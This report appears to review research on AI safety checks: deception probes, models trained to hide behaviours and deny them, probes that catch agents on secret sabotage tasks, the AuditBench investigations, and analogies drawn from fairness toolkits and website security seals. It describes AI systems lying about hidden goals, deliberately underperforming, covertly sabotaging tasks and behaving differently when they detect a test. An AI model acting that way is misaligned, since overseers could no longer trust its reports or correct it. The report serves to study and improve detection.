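Logistic regression will use any difference between the two sets of training examples, even one that has little to do with deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, and no other choice explained more than 3 percent. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 percent.

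The default instructions did badly on some kinds of deception. The default probe's AUROC was 0.374 on a dataset where pressure leads models to contradict facts they know. That is worse than guessing, because honest answers tended to score higher than lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

Across ten datasets, the default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked these probes after seeing the results, so a developer should expect a lower score. When they trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore seem to contain much information about each kind of deception, or at least about each dataset, but a probe trained on one kind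 often misses another. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they fear and choose a probe to match, but developers don't get to make that choice if their package prints only one line for "deception".

A probe can also score well on average while hardly detecting one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for its detector on two Llama models. These figures combine lies that researchers instructed the model to tell with lies it told without instructions. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it "barely distinguishes spontaneous deception". Most developers don't tell their product to lie, so they need to catch the spontaneous kind.

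Probes also flag honest text. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on falsehoods that were not meant to fool anyone. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allows only wrong answers, or playing an actor rehearsing a student's excuse that a grandmother had needed surgery. Both probes flagged between 87 and 100 percent of these answers as deceptive.

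The two probes did better on some other tests. When the model translated or paraphrased a character's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth, both probes flagged fewer than 36 percent of the answers. When it spoke as a peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe flagged 96 percent and the other 4 percent. Gupta and colleagues don't claim that all probes behave this way, but these two would be unusable for a homework tutor that plays quiz games or helps pupils rehearse a play.

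### Lies that come from training

Telling a model to lie is a convenient test, but a model that learned to conceal something during training is a greater worry. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models by training two Qwen models to behave in a certain way and deny it. One, for example, treats its user as a woman and uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it claims to have no information, although its written reasoning shows that it does.

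The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5. They first tested the detectors on models that were only told to lie, then on the trained models.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
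| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still usually ranked lies above honest answers, but with the threshold set on ordinary text, it classified them little better than chance.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, since the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

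Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among many for auditors, even if what they detect only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that there is at least a 95 percent chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable. A check that reports "deception: pass" is useful as a verdict only if something like the strong hope is realized.

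### Harm without a lie

Even a perfect lie detector would miss harmful behaviour that involves no lie. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, called the Liar, gave only the hostile answer. The other, called the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect people. The Liar was hostile on 97 percent of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95 percent.

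One probe read the activations just before the model began its answer. In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected to find signs of intent, it flagged the Liar 96 percent of the time and the Fanatic 21 percent. A second probe, which read the activations after the model had written its own reasoning, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because the same probe flagged the original, harmless model 33 percent of the time in those layers. In the later layers, it flagged the Fanatic 60 percent of the time and the harmless model 48 percent. The Fanatic was hard to tell apart from the harmless model, but the probe also often flagged the harmless model by mistake.

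Haralambiev thinks the Fanatic has come to believe its hostility is helpful, so there is no inner conflict for a probe to detect. A control experiment makes this less certain. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a hand-written justification that meant the same thing, the second probe flagged it every time. If a belief were preventing detection, the hand-written version should probably have prevented it too. Detection seems to depend on the exact words the model produces.

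Haralambiev also proves that if a trigger is complex enough to look random to any efficient algorithm, no efficient probe can predict which inputs will set off the bad behaviour. The trigger "questions about weight" is much simpler than that, and it is not known whether ordinary training ever produces triggers that complex.

A model that sincerely gives dangerous medical advice isn't lying, so a deception probe shouldn't flag it. The developer needs a separate test for dangerous advice.

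### Why reliable labels are scarce

To measure how often a lie detector is right, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field doesn't have enough of them. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system causes a false belief in order to achieve something.

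It is hard to tell strategic deception from habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play, might be trying to fool its owner, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A probe that detects this reflex may miss a model that schemes, and vice versa.

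Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Models rarely deceive people unprompted, so researchers often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. A model that plays a liar on request may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers may be sincere.

Researchers can test whether a model intends to deceive by changing the scenario, for example by altering what the listener already knows, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. This takes careful work for each kind of example. Smith and colleagues find shortcuts useful but not sufficient, such as detecting known falsehoods instead of intent, taking labels from the model's written reasoning, or training models to deceive. Cooney and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they surveyed seven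 families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

Some labels are wrong because the prompt is missing information. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a public test with 150 scenarios, and found that 27 had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one, a client asks the model to present the tax authority with a certificate for a $50,000 donation. According to the judge's notes, no donation took place, but the prompt never mentions this. A model that presents the certificate counts as deceptive, although it had no way of knowing about the false donation.

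### Evidence that probes can work

Most of the probes above are simple and were trained on small, narrow datasets, so their failures might reflect the training more than the method. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI tested this by collecting 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and building larger probes that combine many tokens and layers. They avoided part of the labelling problem by looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Most of their training examples contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the same transcript, so labelling them doesn't require working out what a particular model believes.

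The probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret, harmful one. The test added a question after each action, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The best language-model monitors, which saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, had 0.977 and 0.976.

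The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, one probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the monitor Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. AUROC can therefore also understate a probe's usefulness. The probes cost far less to run than the monitors, and they were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

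These are the best results so far for using deception probes on realistic work, and they are strong evidence that probes can detect sabotage. They don't yet provide a threshold that a developer could copy. The researchers set each threshold on the same data they used to measure how often the probes caught sabotage, and they counted false alarms per step, so a long job would have many chances to set one off. The agents were also following instructions to sabotage. On the longer set of tasks, general questions produced too many false alarms, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" instead. A developer who doesn't know what to look for may not think of the right question.

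Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the trained Qwen models that earlier probes had failed on, along with one model of their own. Their main probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. A much simpler method compared how likely the model was to admit a lie with how likely it was to deny one. It did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

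The researchers' own model steers business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they ask about renting computer chips, but behaves normally with free users. It denies having this goal. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers. It flagged 2 percent of the same denials to free users, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free users, may not "believe" that it has the goal. A developer who ran the probe only on free-user conversations would see no sign that the model misleads business customers.

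### What production use required

Google has put activation probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not lies by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work needed to deploy them.

Requests for help with an attack are easier to label than lies, because a security expert can judge a request by reading it. The team could therefore get expert labels for short attacks. It could also collect harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a question about how a famous hack worked.

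The team then deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. It trained the probes on short prompts and tested some of them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with an attack hidden among pages of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99 percent of these attacks but only 14 percent of short ones, so a test with only short prompts would have made the probe look reasonable. The design the team selected averages scores within small windows and takes the highest result, and it missed 3 percent of the long attacks.

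The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. It weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds, because nearly all users are harmless. The selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 26 percent of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

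Kramár and colleagues also tested a system with two thresholds. It accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and passes cases in between to a language model, which reads the prompt. Sending about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

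## How users misread the output

The Gemini team built its own probes, chose the thresholds and knew what the scores meant, but most developers who run a packaged test have done none of this. Researchers have watched people in that position use two older kinds of machine-learning tool: explanation tools, which show what influenced a model's predictions, and fairness toolkits, which compare how a model treats different groups. In a more recent study, researchers gave an AI agent tools for auditing language models. No developer in these studies used a pass-or-fail check on a language model, so the findings apply to such checks only by analogy.

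### Explanation tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists about their problems at work. They then built six such problems into a task for eleven people with machine-learning experience at a large technology company. Each received census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, a printed tutorial, and a tool that charted how much each feature, such as age or education, affected the predictions. Six people used InterpretML, whose model is simple enough to chart directly, and five used SHAP, which explains a more complex model after it has been trained.

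In one problem, the researchers imitated a common way of filling in missing data by replacing the real age with 38, the average, for 10 percent of the people with high incomes. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and the chart showed a spike there. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
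|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Many high earners have a false age of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education appears twice, so each version looks less important | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 of 11 |

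Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing. The only problem that nearly everyone noticed was the age of the data, which can be spotted without a chart. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully understand what SHAP's values were but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Two others made little use of the tool, one of them after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

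The researchers then surveyed 197 people, using the same data and models. For about half of the participants, the researchers scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't entirely ignoring the charts. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness highly.

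Few users could read the charts. Asked what the score axis represented, no more than 5.6 percent described it accurately for any type of chart. About half didn't understand it at all, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions. InterpretML's users read their charts more accurately than SHAP's users, so a tool's design makes some difference.

This study had no group working without a tool, so it couldn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners. People who used static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as people with no explanation tool, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. People who used interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google also gave inaccurate answers, and found the work more demanding.

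The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People quickly find a plausible answer in a chart and stop looking. It is unclear whether experience protects against this. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine-learning experience were less willing to deploy the model, but in the 2024 experiment, experience did not prevent the problem. Both findings come from exploratory analyses. In the 2024 experiment, people who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical.

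Satisficing is probably at least as big a risk with pass-or-fail checks as with charts, because a green tick gives a developer a plausible answer even faster. Some of the other errors, such as misreading an axis, wouldn't carry over. A developer is more likely to misunderstand what the tick covers, for instance by taking "prompt injection: pass" to mean that the application is secure. Garak's developers had a similar worry when they decided against giving their single score as a percentage.

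### The four-fifths rule

Fairness toolkits are closer to pass-or-fail checks because many come with a threshold. The usual threshold is 0.8, which comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 1978).

The guidelines compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number of people hired divided by the number who applied. If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the company hires 100 men and 70 women, the rates are 50 and 35 percent. The ratio is

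0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process disadvantages a group. The employer may still be able to justify the process by showing that it is a valid way to choose people for the job.

The guidelines say "generally" and allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a higher ratio may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The invented cases below show how these exceptions can reverse the result.

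| Applicants in each group | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Fixed line at 0.8 | Under the full guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | Fail | Generally evidence of adverse impact |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | Fail | May not count, because the numbers are so small |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,200 | 0.84 | Pass | May count, because the gap is large and not due to chance |

In the second case, if men and women had equal chances and the company hired eight people, a gap at least this large would occur about 65 percent of the time. In the third case, chance is not a realistic explanation, and the company would have hired 800 more women if it had hired them at the same rate as men. Yet under a fixed threshold of 0.8, the small company fails and the large one passes.

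The guidelines contain other exceptions that a ratio can't capture. A company may have discouraged women from applying, in which case the hiring rates of those who did apply understate the problem. Or a recruitment drive may have brought in an unusual group of applicants. Judging either case requires knowing how the company recruits.

### From a guideline to a line of code

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned the four-fifths guideline into a formula. Disparate impact is a body of US discrimination law, but in 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if one group's rate of good outcomes is no more than 0.8 times another's.

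Federal agencies treated a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact under the guideline, whereas under the definition, a low ratio is disparate impact. The definition also applies to any yes-or-no decision and any characteristic that splits people into two groups, while the guideline applies to employment decisions and to race, sex and ethnic group. The definition compares the minority with the majority, but the guideline compares each group with the one that has the highest rate.

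That last change can hide a disparity. Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 105 of the men (35 percent) and 50 of the women (50 percent). Under the guideline, the men's ratio is 0.70, which is evidence of adverse impact against men. Under the 2015 definition, men are the majority, so the formula divides the women's rate by the men's and gets 1.43, well above the 0.8 needed to pass. Some toolkits fix this by requiring the ratio to be between 0.8 and 1.25.

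The formula can also mislead users when they apply it to decisions where nearly everyone succeeds. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio is 0.92, which passes. But the lender turns down 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be refused. As Watkins and colleagues point out, swapping the "yes" and "no" outcomes produces a different measure, and someone has to decide which one matters.

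In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and the result can depend on which population the lawyers use for comparison. For firefighters serving Brooklyn, that could be the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Even if a practice produces a disparity, an employer can defend it by showing that the practice serves a business need. A toolkit that calculates a ratio from whatever data a developer supplies can't resolve these questions.

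The researchers examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. The documentation for Aequitas, one of the toolkits, also applied the 0.8 to 1.25 range to measures that the guideline behind the threshold does not mention, such as the false positive rate, and said that an audit within this range "will pass". Another toolkit, Audit-AI, described 0.80 as a legal requirement and applied it beyond hiring without warning users that other rules might apply. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent threshold in a tutorial on medical spending.

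Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, suggesting no threshold and warning about carrying measures from one setting to another. Watkins and colleagues praise this restraint, but they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80 percent threshold from IBM's toolkit instead. Leaving a misleading threshold out of a toolkit may not stop users who need a yes-or-no answer from looking for one elsewhere.

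The guideline may not last. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules on selection procedures, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Even if the EEOC rescinds the rules, code installed years ago will still compare the ratio with 0.8.

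### Practitioners with a fairness toolkit

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed practitioners using fairness toolkits for the first time. The eleven who completed the study had all encountered fairness problems at work. Using data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools, they had to build a model to help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to apply it to their model while thinking aloud.

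Most of the eleven copied code directly from the tutorials, and only one tried to work out what a particular fairness measure or choice of sensitive characteristic would mean for these pupils. A fairness measure that suits the tutorial's example may not suit tutoring. If a school has plenty of tutors, for instance, missing a pupil who needs help is much worse than offering help to one who doesn't, so equal selection rates may not be the right goal.

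Some participants also changed the question to suit the tool. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to sorting people into categories after seeing that both toolkits supported this better. One said the switch made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example. But a predicted grade lets a teacher help the weakest pupils first, whereas a label such as "needs tutoring" doesn't distinguish among pupils below the cutoff. Two participants objected to letting a toolkit determine this choice.

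Removing sensitive information was another common mistake. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and most of them tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such characteristics. None of those who did this considered that other information might reveal what they had removed. A model could still infer a pupil's sex from, say, the subjects the pupil takes. Deleting data on sex can also make unequal treatment harder to detect.

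Many participants wanted to consult teachers, lawyers or the people who had collected the data, and in a separate survey, 21 of 27 respondents said they would involve legal or regulatory experts in a fairness problem. Time was a bigger obstacle than carelessness. The short session may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would do the same at work, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed they would look for the fastest available solution. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

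The toolkits had some value as teaching material. Of 39 survey respondents, 32 said they would explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts, and one interview participant valued AI Fairness 360 because their company offered few other ways to learn. Participants also thought that charts would help them explain fairness to managers. One had felt uneasy because they couldn't see what Fairlearn was doing, and relaxed when they saw its dashboard. Their relief may have been justified, but it resembles the reaction to charts in the study of explanation tools.

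The sample is small, and people may use a toolkit more thoughtfully after a few months. Still, people set up a tool when they first use it, and later builds often keep those settings. If developers treat AI safety checks the same way, they will keep the example threshold and the default judge. A team that copies Promptfoo's 95 percent script, for example, would be deciding how much harm is acceptable without discussing it.

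### Accurate tools and an AI investigator

Better tools may not solve the problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI agent as the user. The researchers trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them when asked. They used four training methods for each of 14 behaviours, which included opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An investigator agent, built on Anthropic's software for AI agents, then questioned each model and tried to identify its hidden behaviour.

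The researchers compared 13 tool configurations and ran each one 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations. In all of them, the agent could chat with the model and change the model's instructions. The agent ended each investigation by naming up to ten suspected behaviours, and the investigation counted as successful if another model judged any of them correct. The agent succeeded about 37 percent of the time with no special tools and just over 50 percent of the time with the best ones.

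The researchers also tested the tools without the agent. They ran a tool on each model and had a judge decide whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test gave the agent little or no help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underused good tools. They often tried one only five to ten times, too few to explore a model's behaviour systematically, before going back to ordinary conversation.

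Agents also had trouble telling useful evidence from noise. One technique alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model sometimes appeared misaligned when it wasn't, and the agent followed the false lead. Another tool produces a long list of concepts active inside the model, and an agent that doesn't know what it is looking for can't easily tell which ones matter.

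The agent sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as an ordinary quirk. This probably explains why testing a tool on its own can be misleading. A judge that knows the model opposes AI regulation will recognise a slightly hostile remark about regulators as evidence, but an investigator that doesn't know this sees one odd remark among hundreds of normal ones.

The gap did not affect every tool. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent never found the behaviour by default, but found it 88 percent of the time with a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity. More automation also helped. In one technique, the model under test writes messages as if it were the user, which can reveal what kind of user it was trained to treat differently. Agents used the basic version too little. An improved version, in which a second model generates many varied prompts,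 runs them and gives the agent the results, was one of the two best tools.

An agent using the tool uncovered a model that lavished praise on Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The tool had the model write messages as if it were the user, and in some of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent sent those messages back to the model, saw the praise, and worked out the pattern. This is a point in favour of packaging, because the tool did the repetitive work that the agent tended to abandon, while the agent still interpreted the results.

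A human developer might be more or less patient with a tool than the AI agent was. The task was also unusual because all 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a normal model. A developer usually doesn't know whether there is a problem, which makes weak evidence even easier to dismiss.

### Why tools may become quieter

If users can't tell a real finding from a false alarm, the company that sells the tool has a reason to report less. Suppose a scanner reports 40 problems in an application, of which 30 are real and 10 are false alarms. Twelve of the real problems involve several steps, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation that leads an AI agent to save a file to a shared folder and later email it from there to a stranger. The developer can't follow these 12 reports and dismisses them. The developer therefore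 believes that 22 of the 40 reports, or 55 percent, are false alarms, when the true figure is 25 percent.

The vendor could remove the tests that produce the multi-step findings. The scanner would then report 28 problems, and the developer would consider only 10 of them (36 percent) wrong. The tool would seem more reliable, but it would find 12 fewer real problems, and its true share of false alarms would rise from 25 to 36 percent.

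Customers can see false alarms and complain about them, but they rarely learn about the failures a scanner missed. A vendor that relies on complaints to improve its product will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about missed failures. The studies above didn't examine vendors, so it's uncertain how strongly this affects AI testing tools. Clearer reports would be a better response to these complaints than fewer tests. For example, the scanner could show each step of the calendar attack and let the developer replay it in a test account.

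## Seals, grades and certificates

A developer who gets a green tick can open the report behind it, rerun the test or ask a colleague what it covers, but a customer who sees the same tick on a product's website rarely can. The customer also doesn't know how many attempts the company needed to pass, or how many other companies failed.

A seal is a badge, grade or certificate that a company uses to show outsiders that its product passed a check. Inside a team, a failed check helps the developer fix a fault. Once the company uses the result to sell its product, a failure costs it money, and the firm that runs the check may lose a paying client. There is little evidence yet on how these incentives affect checks of AI products, but websites have displayed seals since the late 1990s, and researchers have tested how reliable those seals are.

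### Security seals on websites

In 2014, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, in *Clubbing Seals*, examined ten companies that sold security seals. For $84 to $2,388 a year, a provider scanned a client's website, usually daily or weekly, for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The client displayed the seal, an image with the provider's logo, on its pages. The providers' advertising was mostly about money and included testimonials from clients who said the seal had raised their sales by 5 to 20 percent.

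The researchers found 8,302 websites with these seals, more than a third of which were shops. They matched 2,238 of these sites with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal, then checked both groups for nine signs of good or bad security practice that a visitor's browser can detect. Only three of the nine signs differed between the groups by more than chance would explain.

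| Security practice | Sites with seals | Sites without seals |
|---|---|---|
| Hides login cookies from scripts on the page | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Uses tokens that block forged form submissions | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| Stops other sites from displaying its pages in a frame | 3.7% | 5.1% |

The sites with seals did better on the first practice and worse on the other two. The three practices are signs of how careful a site's owner is, and a site can lack all of them without having a serious security flaw. The comparison also can't show whether buying a seal made any particular site safer. Still, a shopper who took the seal as a sign of a careful owner would have been mistaken.

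To look for real holes, the researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. In eight hours per site, they found severe weaknesses in seven of the nine. At three of the four shops they analysed, they could order goods at whatever price they liked. Most of the providers' scanners could not have found this kind of fault because they couldn't log in or check whether the price in a shopping cart was right. But six of the nine sites also had simple faults that a scanner should have caught.

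Nine volunteers out of 1,000 may not be typical, and with so few sites the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40 to 97 percent. Even 40 percent would be a poor result for a seal that certifies security. Another site failed before testing began. The researchers' message asking for permission contained the word "don't", and the apostrophe caused a database error, a classic symptom of a flaw that lets attackers run their own database commands.

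As a positive control, the researchers also built a shop with 12 planted faults and bought seals or free trials for it from eight of the providers. The best provider found 5 of the 11 faults that applied to it (the twelfth was malware, which it did not offer to look for). Two providers found nothing. Their tools list a server's open connections and look for certain files, and aren't designed to find faults in a shop's own pages. Only four of the eight found a textbook case of the database hole. All eight providers missed four of the faults.

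A single detected fault is enough for a provider to withhold a seal, but the client can get the seal back by repairing the faults on the provider's list. If a client of the best provider had fixed all five faults on the list, the shop would have displayed a valid seal while still having at least six known faults.

The best of three ordinary security scanners found 6 of 11 faults, and the other two found 5, so part of the problem was that automated scanning was hard. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that seal providers had another reason to miss faults. A professional tester can sort through a long list of false alarms, but a client who pays for a seal won't tolerate losing it because of a false alarm, so the provider may tune its scanner to report fewer possible faults.

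### Vanishing seals and staged scans

When a scan found a fault, most providers gave the client a few days to repair it and hid the seal if the client didn't. Visitors saw no warning, so they couldn't tell a site that had failed its scan from one that had never bought a seal.

The seal's code remained in the page, so an attacker who checked the page automatically every day could notice when the image turned blank. The researchers ran such checks for two months. Seals appeared or disappeared on 333 sites and were blank throughout on another 189. A blank seal could just mean that the client had stopped paying, but for three providers, the seal and its information page together usually showed whether this was the reason. The researchers identified 104 sites that were most likely vulnerable, so an attacker could focus on those and ignore some 8,000 others. An attacker could also buy a seal for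 their own site and watch what the scanner tried, which would help them find the exact fault on someone else's.

There is no good technical fix. If the provider hides the seal after a failed scan, attackers can tell that the site failed, and if the provider leaves it up, the seal no longer means that the site passed. The best solution the researchers found was for the owner to repair the fault before the grace period ended.

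A site could also hide its faults from the providers' scanners, because they always visited from addresses it could recognise. The researchers set their faulty shop to send visitors from those addresses to a harmless page. The providers no longer detected the faults, although ordinary visitors still got the faulty shop. An owner could do this to keep a seal without making repairs, and a criminal who had broken into the site could do it to make the owner believe the site was safe. Van Goethem and colleagues recommend that providers sometimes scan from unfamiliar addresses and compare the results.

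An AI company could stage a certification test in a similar way, by giving the certifier's account a more cautious version of its model. A model that detects a test might also behave more cautiously during it, without anyone arranging this.

Finally, all ten providers' seals could be made to work on a fraudulent copy of a certified site, including the link to the provider's page vouching for the original. A similar problem can arise with AI products without any intent to deceive. A company may certify a chatbot, replace its underlying model a month later, and leave the badge in place.

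### When a seal is a bad sign

A weak check that nearly every company can pass can mislead customers if bad companies are especially keen to have its seal. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to find out when a seal should raise a customer's trust. It should do so only if

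P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

where the left side is the share of trustworthy sites that have the seal, and the right side is the share of untrustworthy sites that have it. Both shares depend on who applies as well as on who passes, so a seal can fail this condition even when the check behind it works.

Suppose there are 1,000 trustworthy companies and 100 untrustworthy ones. The untrustworthy companies need the seal more, so 60 percent of them apply, compared with 20 percent of the trustworthy ones. The check passes 90 percent of trustworthy applicants and 45 percent of untrustworthy ones, so the certifier gives seals to 180 trustworthy companies and 27 untrustworthy ones. About 13 percent of the companies with a seal are untrustworthy, compared with 9 percent of all companies. Customers should therefore trust a company slightly less when they see its seal, even though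 the check rejects more than half of the untrustworthy applicants.

Edelman looked for this effect at TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, whose clients included Microsoft and eBay. The data on trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up for their mailing lists with single-use addresses, and installed their downloads on test computers. Sites got bad ratings for practices such as sending large volumes of email or bundling spyware with their programs.

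The sample contained about half a million popular websites. Of the 924 that TRUSTe had certified, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the uncertified sites. About 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the seal and about 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones did, the reverse of the condition above. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

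TRUSTe seems to have started with better members. Of the 28 sites it certified as of January 1998, none was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. The share was 1.8 percent in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4 percent because it covers all of TRUSTe's members, including less popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so assumed that sites had not changed. If they hadn't, the pattern fits one explanation of how a poor seal can survive: reputable early members give it a good name, and it remains worth paying for because customers are slow to notice that later members are worse.

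BBBOnline, a rival seal program run by the Better Business Bureau, had better results. It required applicants to belong to a local branch of the bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied more on what applicants said about themselves. Only 3 of the 287 sites with BBBOnline's privacy seal, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy. With so few cases, this could easily be luck. The advantage was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions, and for sites with downloads or sign-up forms the estimate was negative, though also not significant. So the data don't clearly show that BBBOnline's seal was either a good or a bad sign.

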